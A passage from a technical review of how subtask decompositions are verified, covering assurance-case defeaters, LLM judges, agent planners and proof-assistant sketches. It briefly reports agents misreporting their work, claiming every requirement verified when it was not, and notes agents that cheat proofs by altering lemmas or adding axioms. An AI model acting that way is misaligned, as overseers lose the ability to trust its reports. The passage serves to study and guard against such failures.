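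Shefa and colleagues judged each requirement separately, so a requirement missing from the set altogether would not have counted as a flaw.

### Safety arguments and defeaters

An assurance case is a hierarchy of claims with evidence at the bottom. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which claims are "goals" and pieces of evidence are "solutions". An assurance case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

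The sub-claims in an assurance case usually support the parent claim without entailing it, as Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) explain in *CoDefeater*. For example, engineers can support the claim that a drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission by citing the battery's age, its charge reading and the planned flight time, but the drone could still run out of power. They could never finish ruling out every way this might happen, so they aim for an argument strong enough to act on.

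A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. One defeater for the battery claim is "Unless the battery monitor is not calibrated/inaccurate". Any counterexample to a refinement would also be a defeater, but many defeaters are weaker and describe only a possible problem. Engineers respond by investigating the problem, adding evidence or changing the claim.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted the defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories. For logical faults they use a classification with the same headings as Johnson and Blair's criteria: relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. Among their examples of insufficient arguments are these:

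- The wind is below the drone's limit now, so the wind is safe. (There may be gusts.)
- The drone has a collision avoidance system, so it is safe. (It needs one, but it needs other things too.)

Other defeaters describe events, such as a pilot miscalculating the length of the mission. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites Graydon's objection that such defeaters are hazards or failure conditions, which differ from flaws in logic. The distinction matters when scoring a model's output, because listing what could go wrong with a drone is easier than finding a danger that no existing sub-claim addresses, and only the latter exposes a gap in the argument.

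### Models as reviewers of assurance cases

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers pain relief and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard:

- Argument comprehension: can a reader trace how the evidence connects to the main claim?
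- Well-formedness: are there structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims without support?
- Expressive sufficiency: is the argument complete, unambiguous and understandable as written?
- Criticism and defeat: are the premises, taken together, convincing enough to support the conclusion, and what would defeat them?

In assurance cases, the "criticism and defeat" criterion corresponds to joint sufficiency. Yu and colleagues collected 960 reviews using a plain prompt, one with step-by-step instructions, and one that added a worked example.

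Each model rated the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). For criticism and defeat, the models disagreed about individual cases, with chance-corrected agreement between −0.15 and 0.15, depending on the prompt. They do seem to agree that the arguments were middling overall, since the average ratings ranged from 2.65 to 3.65. The agreement measure treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, which exaggerates the problem, but ratings this inconsistent are still of little use to an engineer.

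Yu and colleagues could not calculate error rates because no public answer key exists. Instead, one of them scored the reviews by hand after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. The table shows the scores for criticism and defeat with the worked example, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.15 |
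| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.2 | 2.35 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.35 |

The reviews gave detailed explanations but were only moderately useful. Some referred to parts of the argument that did not exist. Others included complaints about supporting documents that the researchers had not supplied.

The most worrying weakness is that all four models missed some goals that had no support, which is about the easiest kind of gap to find. Sometimes they missed every one, though Yu and colleagues don't say how often. DeepSeek-R1 did notice that a goal in the pump's safety case, G3, "Overinfusion is mitigated", had no supporting argument or evidence, and it suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini noticed this too, but then made the same criticism of a supported goal that the engineers had also labelled G3. These are old models, and newer ones may well do better.

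### A verdict or an objection

An engineer can do little with a rating of 3 out of 5 except trust it or repeat the review. But an engineer can check a specific objection from a model, such as a possible calibration error in the battery monitor, by looking for a calibration record and for a sub-claim that covers the monitor. Once someone has confirmed the objection, the model's general reliability no longer matters, just as the shuttling train refutes the first railway refinement whoever thought of it.

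In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could produce such objections. They gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time, asked for all its defeaters, and compared its answers with those written by analysts. The claims came from the drone battery argument (6 claims, 20 defeaters) and an argument about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam (61 claims, 103 defeaters). GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

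It also suggested five plausible defeaters for the battery that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging something, such as birds, which apparently attack drones quite often.

Some of the 17 defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed challenged unstated assumptions. For example, one claim about the collider depends on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal could make everything appear normal. GPT-3.5 treated the choice of signal as correct. This resembles judges' tendency to fill gaps in everyday arguments, although here the model may have lacked the technical knowledge.

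The match rates are a poor measure of how much work the method takes to use. A model that lists enough possible problems will match many of the analysts' concerns, and the researchers mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints, without counting them. GPT-3.5 was also given only the claim, so it could not rule out defeaters that the rest of the argument already addressed.

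An objection has to be specific before anyone can check it. In one review of the Baidu case, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that a set of operational testing logs supported two different claims and might not be comprehensive enough for both. The same doubt could be raised about almost any evidence, but this objection is useful because it identifies the logs an engineer can check and the claims that depend on them.

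Experts also seem to agree more about where an objection applies than about its reasoning. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed how two experts had scored 171 model-written defeaters for a cruise control system and the CERN system. The experts rated what each defeater said was wrong, where, and why. Kappa for "where" was 0.442 for the cruise control and 0.329 for CERN, while kappa for "why" was −0.024 and 0.147. The experts gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 cruise control defeaters, but they gave top marks so often that chance alone would have produced about as many matches.

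People may also accept an objection because it is well put. *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos et al., 2024) compared a model's verdicts on requirements with those of human participants. In one project, when participants judged independently, the model seemed to have wrongly flagged 25 of 90 items. When they could see the model's verdict and explanation, the number fell to 5. The explanations may have revealed real flaws that the participants had missed, or they may have persuaded participants to accept mistaken objections. Telling these apart would require showing people persuasive explanations of flaws that don't exist.

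Asking a model for objections doesn't remove the risk of wrong acceptance either, because an engineer may take a lack of objections to mean that the argument is adequate. The wrong acceptance rate is then the share of inadequate arguments for which the model raises no valid objection. A model that objects to every argument never gives engineers this reason to approve one, but they may learn to ignore its objections.

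### Removing a sub-claim on purpose

None of these assurance-case studies measures how often a model accepts an argument that lacks something it needs. Yu and colleagues had no answer key, and Gohar and colleagues (2024) asked for defeaters, so the models had no option to accept the argument. *ReqGenX* (2026), a study of models that rewrite requirements documents, recommends that researchers evaluate a judge's risk of false acceptance as well as its overall accuracy, and this advice applies equally to assurance cases.

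The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could copy assurance cases that experts consider adequate and delete one sub-claim from each copy, along with everything beneath it. They would renumber the remaining claims so that no gap in the labels revealed the deletion. A judge would then assess the intact and damaged versions in random order, and the researchers would count how often it rejected intact cases and how often it accepted damaged ones.

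Most of the work would go into producing a good answer key. Some sub-claims are superfluous, so experts would have to confirm that each deletion weakened the argument too much. They would also have to agree on how much support is enough, since even the intact argument doesn't entail its conclusion.

Such a test would still delete only sub-claims that an engineer had thought of, whereas the dangerous omissions may be assumptions that never appeared in any version. Safety cases for systems that later failed would be a better source of such omissions. Gohar and colleagues (2024) mention a system that warns when aircraft are flying too low. Its failure led to a major accident, which investigators traced partly to flawed reasoning in the system's safety case. The accident is probably in current models' training data, though, so the researchers would have to disguise the system first.

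## Agents that check each subtask but not the decomposition

A program can test an agent's list of subgoals by carrying out exactly what is on it and checking whether the task gets done. This is a harder test than a safety argument allows, since people can assess a safety argument only by reading it. Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) ran the subgoal test on seven models in *LLM-BabyBench*, using a simulated grid of rooms, doors, keys and coloured objects.

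### What model-written lists leave out

Each model received a text description of the whole grid, including every object's position, and a mission, such as picking up a green key after opening a red door and going to a blue one. It had to answer with a list of subgoals of five kinds: go next to something, open, close, pick up and drop. A program called OmniBot, which can solve every mission in the set, then carried out the list. OmniBot received only the list, not the mission, but it could add its own subgoals if something, such as a closed door, blocked one on the list.

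The paper uses three measures:

- The comprehension rate is the share of attempts that complete the mission when OmniBot may insert as many subgoals as it needs.
- The precision rate is the share that complete it when OmniBot inserts nothing.
- The Assistance Curve Integral is the share of OmniBot's work that the list saves. If OmniBot's own decomposition has M subgoals and it has to insert N into the model's list, the score is (M − N)/M. The score is zero if the mission fails or N exceeds M.

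The table gives the precision rate followed by the comprehension rate, in percent, for the four strongest models.

| Subgoals needed | Missions | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 131 | 95 / 97 | 92 / 96 | 78 / 85 | 90 / 98 |
| 3–4 | 109 | 71 / 76 | 58 / 85 | 59 / 80 | 42 / 75 |
| 5–6 | 30 | 59 / 89 | 21 / 89 | 19 / 76 | 7 / 87 |
| 7–9 | 31 | 37 / 74 | 5 / 79 | 14 / 60 | 0 / 74 |
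| 10 or more | 19 | 0 / 67 | 0 / 72 | 0 / 70 | 0 / 56 |

The other three models also had a precision rate of zero on the 19 longest missions. Each model tried each mission three times, so none of the 399 lists worked as written.

The missing subgoals were mostly door openings. For the mission with the green key, GPT-5.4 wrote five subgoals: go to the red door, open it, go to the blue door, go to the key, pick it up. The route passes through three more closed doors, which the list omits. OmniBot inserted 11 subgoals and completed the mission. OmniBot's own decomposition had 20 subgoals, so GPT-5.4's list scored 0.45 for assistance. In the longest missions, the models included 57% of the necessary pick-ups but only 23% of the necessary door openings. They usually included openings for the doors that the mission named and left out the others.

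The scoring behind the zeros is a little harsh. When a mission involves picking something up, OmniBot's method also requires putting it down again, a step that models can't be expected to include. But for six of the seven models, at least 82% of the lists for these missions also needed an extra door opening, so this convention can't explain much of those models' failure. The figure for Kimi, the seventh model, was 51%. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, and more reasoning might help. Kimi, which typically reasoned for several minutes, did best on missions that needed seven to nine subgoals.

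### How an executor can hide the gap

On the longest missions, between 53% and 72% of attempts succeeded when OmniBot could add to the list, but every one of those lists was unusable by itself. A developer who looked only at whether missions succeeded would miss this problem until someone replaced OmniBot with an executor that follows only the list.

GPT-5.4's list is arguably complete by the KAOS definition, because an agent that achieves all five subgoals in order has accomplished the mission. But the list lacks a way to achieve them. KAOS has a separate rule that subgoals must be refined until a single agent can achieve each one. "Go to the blue door" meets that standard for OmniBot but not for an executor that stops at the first closed door. A judge therefore can't assess whether a list needs more detail without knowing what the executor can do.

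OmniBot can hide some gaps in a list of subgoals, but not all. It can open a door on the way to the key, but because it isn't given the mission, it can't add "pick up the key" to a list that omits it. An executor given the original task could add that step too, which would make the list look even better.

Lists also leave things out in less artificial settings. *DevicesWorld* (2026) tests agents that work across several devices. It sorts the runs in which an agent declared success but failed the final check into five categories, one of which is omitting a required subgoal. That category accounts for at most about a quarter of these runs, since the two most common are wrong final outputs (45.1%) and unmet conditions across devices (25.7%).

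### Tests written by the planner

Many agent systems check the result of each subtask, sometimes thoroughly. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra et al., 2025) describes VeriMAP, in which a planner (GPT-4.1) splits the task into subtasks and writes tests for each one, some as Python code and others as instructions for a model judge. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, carries out each subtask without seeing the original task. It has up to three attempts to produce a result that passes every test. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan.

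Xu and colleagues compared this with a similar system in which a generic model judge checks each result against the subtask's instructions. The table shows wrong acceptances and wrong rejections in percent.

| | Planner's tests: wrongly accepted | Planner's tests: wrongly rejected | Generic judge: wrongly accepted | Generic judge: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 21.2 | 4.8 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
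| HumanEval (programming) | 2.1 | 18.6 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 23.0 | 21.6 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.4 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 55.4 | 1.0 | 65.4 | 1.4 |

These look like shares of all tasks, which makes them lower than the wrong acceptance and rejection rates used so far. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic judge's 71.6% is exactly the share of tasks that its system got wrong, so it must have accepted every wrong program. On the same reading, the planner's tests accepted about 39% of the wrong programs and rejected about 53% of the right ones. (HumanEval doesn't quite fit. The generic judge wrongly accepted 13.5%, but its system got only 11.0% of the tasks wrong.)

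The planner's tests helped most in programming, where they were mostly code. On the news questions, where nearly all were instructions for a model judge, they wrongly accepted slightly more than the generic judge did.

On the Olympiad problems, more than half of all tasks ended with a wrong answer that had passed the planner's tests. These made up about 94% of the wrong answers. The system keeps trying until the tests pass, which probably accounts for much of this, as it did for GPT-4 in Blocksworld. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of these failures came from lax tests and how many from missing or badly chosen subtasks.

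VeriMAP has no check that would catch a missing subtask. The planner writes tests only for the subtasks it has thought of, and it reconsiders the plan only when a test fails. If every listed subtask passes, the system returns its answer. The executor can't report a missing subtask either, because it doesn't know what the subtasks are for. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies heavily on the planner, and that a weaker planner may produce poor decompositions or tests.

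A planner can, however, write a test for one subtask that catches a mistake made in another. One Olympiad problem gives an equation in x and a, and asks for a value of x that is not a solution for any a. Both systems rearranged the equation to express a as a fraction and looked for values of x that make the denominator zero, which gave 2 and −2. But −2 also makes the numerator zero, and it solves the original equation for every a. The generic judge had only the work on the fraction and accepted both values. VeriMAP's plan passed the original equation to the next subtask, with a test that checked the values against it and exposed the mistake.

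### Asking a model whether anything is missing

Some systems do check the decomposition. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements for a list of subtasks. Solvability means that each subtask has at least one available agent that can resolve it alone. Completeness means that the subtasks together include all the necessary information from the user's request. Non-redundancy means that no subtask is irrelevant or duplicated. A model called a detector checks for missing information and redundant subtasks, while a separate trained model predicts whether an agent can solve each subtask.

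This definition of completeness is weaker than joint sufficiency. GPT-5.4's list for the green key would meet it, because the list contains everything the mission mentions. As with the coverage reviews of requirements, comparing the list with the request can't reveal that the task requires something the user never mentioned. The solvability check might catch that the list omits the doors, if the model making the prediction accounts for the executor's inability to open doors unprompted.

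CAPER, a system for laboratory robots by Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), uses a broader check. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, turns a goal such as growing crystals into a list of subtasks. The same model then checks whether each subtask fits the overall objective, whether the list contains contradictions, redundancies or omissions, and whether the order is right, for example whether the robot would heat a mixture before adding the reagent. The model revises the list until it is consistent.

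The main experiments don't test this check by itself. When Yang and colleagues removed the whole task-level planner, the success rate in simulation fell from 52.3% to 43.6% for mixing and from 30.1% to 21.5% for growing crystals. Planning therefore seems to help on longer tasks, but it's unclear how much of that gain, if any, came from the check. The model could also stop revising because it overlooked the same omission twice.

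A list of subtasks can easily depend on an unstated assumption, as the paper's example shows. For "mix reagents A and B", Yang and colleagues suggest subtasks such as "add reagent A" and "add reagent B". If the list has no other subtasks, it is sufficient only for liquids that mix without stirring.

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) measured a check of this kind in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*. They took 100 records of people doing simulated household tasks and marked the faults by hand. These were unnecessary, contradictory or missing actions, such as slicing the bread but never assembling the sandwich. Four models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, found 68% to 80% of the faults in a single pass, and 85% to 100% of their objections were correct.

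These figures are respectable, but they combine missing actions with unnecessary ones. Only the unnecessary actions appear in the text the judge reads, so a judge could score well overall and still overlook many omissions.

LLM-BabyBench would be a good place to measure this separately. Researchers could show a model each list, tell it what the executor can do, and ask whether the list would complete the mission. OmniBot could provide the right answers automatically. The models might do well, because they were much better at following a given sequence of actions than at planning one. Kimi predicted the final state correctly 93% of the time for sequences of 26 or more actions. A judge that tracked each move square by square would have a good chance of noticing when the agent reached a closed door.

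### A chain of subtasks that passes every check

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) bases its design on the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope. The design checks each result against its subtask, the collected results against the decomposition, and the final answer against the original question, but the pilot study leaves out the second check.

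They show the consequences with a question that takes several steps. It asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent's plan had four subtasks:

1. Find the region where Esparza was born. The agent found Guadalajara in Mexico, which is correct.
2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region. It found Giovanni Battista Caviglia, which is wrong.
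3. Find the explorer of the east coast of the region in result 2. It found James Cook.
4. Find the navigator whose name is result 3. It found no answer and searched until its budget ran out.

The first three results passed every check. Each was a non-empty answer of the expected type that appeared in one of the retrieved texts. But subtask 3 needs a region from subtask 2, which returns a person. Afoud and Wu point out that simply comparing these types would have stopped the chain there, without using a model.

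The plan has a second fault, which comparing types would not fix. None of the four subtasks is to identify the navigator's son, so even correct results would not have answered the question.

In the pilot, an agent with checks but no planner answered 8 of 10 questions correctly. With a planner added, it answered 1 of 10. This is very weak evidence about decompositions in general, because the ten attempts were two passes over the same five questions with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Afoud and Wu also write that the second pass reproduced the first exactly, which seems inconsistent with a single correct answer, since two identical passes would give an even total. The planning agent was also at a disadvantage because its four subtasks shared a budget of twelve steps, leaving three each. The result therefore doesn't show that checking the decomposition would have prevented the drop in correct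 answers.

One version of the agent did include a judge that checked the plan for joint sufficiency, that is, whether the steps would answer the question if each succeeded. The judge rejected all five plans, typically because the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. Afoud and Wu object that no plan can guarantee what a search will return. The judge seems to have applied something like the strict, logical standard to a task where a good chance of success would have been enough.

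Nobody labelled the plans as adequate or inadequate, so there is no error rate to report. With every plan rejected, the agent fell back on answering without one and got four of the five questions right. Rejecting them all worked well here, but a judge that always rejects can't help anyone choose between plans.

### A reliable judge with the wrong questions

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, built a system that splits a mathematics problem into subproblems, solves them, checks the solutions and combines them into an answer. A judge that uses SymPy, a program for exact algebra, checks the solutions, and a language model does the other steps. The judge passed all 42 of its unit tests, which are small cases with known answers.

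The whole system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 every time. Yin attributes the variation mainly to the model's decompositions, and describes two ways a correct judge could fail to help.

In an invented example, an agent must find the largest value of x² when x lies between −3 and 2. A sound decomposition calculates x² at both ends of the range and at the turning point, x = 0. This gives 9, 4 and 0, so the answer is 9.

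Yin calls the first failure "decomposition contamination". The model gives the judge the wrong subproblems, for instance by listing only x = 2 and x = 0. The model solves them, getting 4 and 0, and the judge correctly confirms both results. The model then takes the larger one and answers 4. The judge makes no mistake, but the model never gives it x = −3 to check.

The second failure is "combination tampering". This time the model lists all three subproblems and correctly gets 9, 4 and 0, but it combines them incorrectly and reports 4. The judge confirms the three results but doesn't check how they are combined, so the final answer is wrong even though all three verdicts are correct. In one of Yin's runs, a separate check on the final answer caught an error of this kind, where the system had given the range as −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

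A check on the final answer can also miss that the answer is incomplete. One problem had two solutions, a = 0 and a = 2, and the system gave only the second. Substituting 2 into the equation confirmed that it was a solution, so the answer passed. The omission showed up only when the judge solved the equation itself and compared its solutions with the system's.

Yin's study shows that these failures happen but not how often. It covers 20 problems and one family of models, and Yin wrote the 42 unit cases. Because the model alone already solved everything, the study couldn't show any benefit from checking. On harder problems, splitting the work might prevent more errors than it causes.

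### Three different checks

All these systems verify something, but "verified" can refer to any of three checks:

- Each subtask is done: its result meets the subtask's own requirements.
- The subtasks suffice: if all of them are done, the original task is achieved.
- The results were combined correctly: the final outcome follows from the results of the subtasks.

Passing one of these checks is little evidence of passing the others. VeriMAP's tests and Yin's judge mainly check whether each subtask is done, while CAPER's self-review and VReAct's plan judge check whether the subtasks suffice. Afoud and Wu's pilot left out a comparison that would have covered how the results fit together. *Meta-Agent* (2026) makes a related distinction when it traces failures, classifying each as local to one agent, inherited from an earlier agent, or structural, meaning it comes from a flawed decomposition.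 The James Cook error was inherited, and the missing request for the son was structural.

Sufficiency is the only one of the three that an agent can check before doing any work, which matters when mistakes are expensive or irreversible, as in a laboratory. It is also the hardest to check automatically when tasks are described in ordinary language, although a proof assistant can check it when the task is a theorem and the subtasks are lemmas. Splitting tasks repeatedly makes the problem worse because errors can accumulate.

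A reliable test for the original task can catch all three kinds of failure when applied to the finished work. A programming task may come with such a test suite. However, the test won't show which stage went wrong. Many tasks also have no such test, so agents make up their own.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs by agents that couldn't see the criteria for success. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and in every report it claimed to have verified all the requirements. In one run, the agent compared its hardware design's output at one video frame with its own reference model at a different frame. It found no difference and took this as proof that every pixel was right. In three runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its solution, such as a defect in its own testing code. It later failed tests that covered the discrepancy it had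 dismissed.

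## Decompositions checked by a proof assistant

Mathematicians often break the goal of proving a theorem into smaller results, called lemmas, and show that the theorem follows from them. If an agent does this in a formal language, a program can check whether the lemmas are enough before anyone has proved any of them. Most of the agents in the previous section had no such check.

### Assuming the lemmas

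A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in an exact language. Its core, the kernel, checks every step. Two of the best known are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Both let the user leave a gap in a proof, by writing `sorry` in Lean or `admit` in Rocq. The program then accepts the missing piece without proof, checks the rest and reports that the proof is incomplete.

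Take the theorem that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 24. One way to prove it is to show that the product is divisible by 3 and by 8. In Lean, the decomposition looks like this:

```lean
theorem four_in_a_row (n : Nat) :
    24 ∣ n * (n+1) * (n+2) * (n+3) := by
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n+1) * (n+2) * (n+3) := by sorry
  have h8 : 8 ∣ n * (n+1) * (n+2) * (n+3) := by sorry
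  omega
```

The lines that begin with `have` state the two lemmas without proving them. The last line calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic, which has to derive divisibility by 24 from divisibility by 3 and by 8. It succeeds, so the lemmas are sufficient.

If a model had proposed 4 and 6 instead, both lemmas would be true, but `omega` would fail and Lean would reject the sketch, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. A hurried reader might well miss the error, since 4 × 6 = 24.

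A proof assistant never wrongly accepts that a set of subgoals together implies the goal, however unreliable the model that wrote the sketch. A rejection is less informative because the program checks only the argument it is given, so a misspelt name can cause it to reject a good decomposition.

A proof assistant can also accept a decomposition that isn't useful. In an example from *LEAP* (2026), an agent system for proving theorems in Lean, a proposed lemma restated an earlier goal. Lean accepted this because a statement follows from itself. LEAP therefore has a language model review whether each decomposition simplifies the problem, and without this reviewer the agent failed even after eight attempts. *Hilbert* (2025) uses a model to judge whether the subgoals it has not yet proved are true and correctly stated. Both systems rely on the proof assistant to check that the lemmas suffice and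 use the model to guess whether they are worth pursuing.

### ProsaBuddy

Real-time software has to finish each job by its deadline. Researchers publish mathematical tests for whether a set of jobs will always meet their deadlines, and some of the published proofs behind these tests have turned out to be wrong. Prosa is a library of such results with proofs that the Rocq proof assistant can check.

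*ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that proves new lemmas on top of this library. A primary agent splits a lemma into subgoals and writes a proof skeleton with `admit` in place of each subgoal's proof. Once Rocq accepts the skeleton, the primary agent gives each subgoal to a subagent. If a subagent fails, it reports what was missing, and the primary agent revises the decomposition while keeping the finished proofs. Liu and colleagues explain that an invalid decomposition that exists only in the agent's free-form reasoning may go unnoticed until subagents fail.

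Their small example proves a + c ≤ b + d from the subgoals a ≤ b and c ≤ d. As printed, the lemma places no conditions on the four numbers, so it is false (for example, when a is 1 and the others are 0). They presumably left the conditions out to keep the example short. The skeleton is still valid because the lemma follows from the subgoals, and the problem would appear only when a subagent tried to prove a ≤ b.

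The main test used 24 lemmas from the scheduling literature, with GPT-5.4 as the model. ProsaBuddy proved 17. OpenCode, a general coding agent, proved three, and four other Rocq provers each proved between one and three. These results are mostly from single runs, but Liu and colleagues ran ProsaBuddy five times on each of six of the lemmas, and it succeeded in 27 of the 30 runs.

Much of that success did not depend on splitting the lemma. With decomposition switched off, a single agent proved 14 of the 24. The three lemmas proved only with decomposition were among the harder ones, where decomposition would be expected to help, though a difference of three in single runs could partly be luck. ProsaBuddy was also given the human-written proofs from the literature as hints, and without them it proved 15 of the 24. On lemmas taken from the Prosa library, without hints, it proved all 20 that had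 short proofs but only one of the five with the longest proofs.

The primary agent chose the main steps fairly well, especially with hints, but often failed to break them down finely enough for a subagent to prove. Liu and colleagues added written guidelines for breaking the steps down. They also had a model try to extract such guidelines from records of earlier attempts, but the results were poor, probably because the model could not trace a late failure back to the decomposition that caused it.

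A finished proof still goes through an audit, because an agent can cheat to make a file compile by changing the lemma, weakening a definition or adding an axiom, which is a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The audit checks that Rocq accepts the file, that the proof contains only proof commands, and that nothing outside the proof has changed except imports from trusted libraries. *LLM2Cert* (2026) does much the same in Lean. It locks the theorem's statement and allows only three standard axioms, so it rejects any proof with a leftover `sorry`, which Lean records as an axiom.

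### How often the check fails

Liu and colleagues do not report what share of skeletons Rocq rejected. That share could indicate how often the agent misjudges sufficiency, because an agent that submits a decomposition presumably takes it to be sufficient.

The results in *TheoremForge* (Tao and Xu, 2026) allow an estimate for another system. Specialised models translate a mathematics problem into Lean and try to prove it. If they fail, Gemini 3 Flash writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a sketch with holes. If Lean rejects the sketch, Gemini has one chance to repair it.

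Of 2,000 problems, 289 ended with a proof. Tao and Xu attribute 47.8% of the 1,711 failures, or about 820 problems, to sketching. They also report 575 sketches that compiled. If each of these came from a different problem, which fits their other totals, Lean accepted no sketch for about 59% of the problems that reached the sketching stage.

The share of insufficient decompositions may be lower than 59%, because Lean also rejects sketches for errors of notation. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) lists both mismatched types and lemmas that do not entail the main theorem among the common errors in such sketches. Counting the two kinds of error separately would show how much of the 59% is due to poor judgement rather than mistakes in writing Lean.

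*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of proofs that failed even though their plan was right. The lemma concerns a network in which no point has more than n connections and a point v has exactly n. It says that the maximum is still n after removing a certain other point that is not connected to v. GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs, and Rocq rejected all of them. All eight correctly planned to show that the new maximum is at most n and at least n. But each relied on between two and five lemmas that did not exist, and seven compared numbers using the wrong notion of "at most".

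Zhang and colleagues built a system, QUARRY, in which such invented lemmas are no longer a mistake. The model states the lemmas it would like to have, Rocq checks that the theorem follows from them, and the system then tries to prove them. Here it found a decomposition into four lemmas:

1. Removing a point never raises the maximum.
2. Removing a point that is not connected to v leaves v with as many connections as before.
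3. The maximum is at least the number of connections of any given point.
4. A description of which connections remain after a removal.

The first lemma shows that the new maximum is at most n, and the second and third together show that it is at least n. The printed argument does not use the fourth lemma, although that lemma may help to prove the second. Rocq does not reject a decomposition for including an unneeded lemma, because it checks what KAOS calls completeness but not minimality.

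Sketches that pass the check often fail later. In Tao and Xu's experiment, only about one in ten of the 575 sketches led to a finished proof. They write that many were logically unsound or led to subgoals that could not be justified. QUARRY samples up to eight decompositions and tries the one whose hardest lemma looks easiest. Ranking the valid decompositions this way, instead of taking them in their original order, raised the share of theorems it proved by three or four percentage points on each of three test sets.

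(A high acceptance rate can also come from the method. *MechMath* (2026) starts with a failed proof and replaces the faulty parts with `sorry` until Lean accepts what remains. Nearly any proof can become an acceptable sketch in this way, if enough of it turns into holes.)

### Event-B Agent

Event-B is a language for modelling software as a set of events. Each event has guards, the conditions under which it may happen, and actions, which change the model's variables. An invariant is a statement that must always stay true.

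In Event-B, engineers start with an abstract model and replace it step by step with more detailed ones. Each replacement is called a refinement. The word doesn't mean a set of subgoals here, but the claim is similar, because the detailed events together must preserve what the abstract model guaranteed. A tool generates the proof obligations, which are the statements someone has to prove to show this. For example, a detailed event may happen only when its abstract counterpart could have, and its effect must match.

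*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to build such models from English requirements. In one example, a program finds the smallest value in a list. The abstract model requires only that the program stop at a position j that holds the smallest value. The detailed model adds a position i that moves along the list while j marks the smallest value so far.

A "gluing invariant" connects the two models. During the search, the smallest value before position i is at j. When i reaches the end of the list, the positions before it cover the whole list, so j is the right answer. GPT-5 proposes the invariant, and the system accepts it only if a model checker finds no counterexample and the related proofs succeed.

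Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 27 systems, with an average of 182 proof obligations each. A requirement counts as covered if the model contains it and as fulfilled if the related obligations also have proofs.

| | Obligations proved | Requirements covered | Requirements fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and automatic provers | 89.2% | 92.5% | 69.0% |
| Cursor, a coding agent | 90.1% | 89.3% | 68.9% |
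| PAT-Agent, which relies on model checking | 95.6% | 92.1% | 75.8% |
| Event-B Agent | 97.9% | 97.1% | 93.8% |

The last column is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the assumption that a requirement fulfilled in an abstract model stays fulfilled in the detailed ones. That follows only if the refinement obligations hold, and the agent proved 92.6% of these overall and 82.1% in the nine most complex systems. GPT-5 also labelled which part of each model expresses which requirement, so much of the translation behind the score seems to be unchecked.

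When a proof fails, the agent may repair the model as well as the proof. Of the operations that contributed to a successful proof, 38% changed only the model and 19% changed both. Many of these changes correct real errors. In the search example, the agent added the guard that i is at least 1, which was always true because the search starts at 1.

Other repairs deserve more suspicion. One rule applies when the agent has to prove that x = y but knows only an indirect relation, such as f(x) = f(y). The agent may then add an axiom that f(x) = f(y) implies x = y, if this seems suitable. In KAOS terms, this axiom is a domain assumption. Wang and colleagues correctly argue that repairs can't make the proofs unsound, because the provers have to accept every proof and the system replays them all after each change to the model. But a prover can't check whether a new axiom is true of the actual system.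 ProsaBuddy's audit would reject such an axiom. Event-B Agent can't use the same audit, because the audit would have to lock the model that the agent is still writing.

Model checking found no error in a model that PAT-Agent produced for the same task, even though the model worked only for lists whose smallest value is 3. The model set two variables to 3 at the start and never gave them any other value, and it could stop only when one of them equalled the smallest value in the list.

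### Proving the wrong statement

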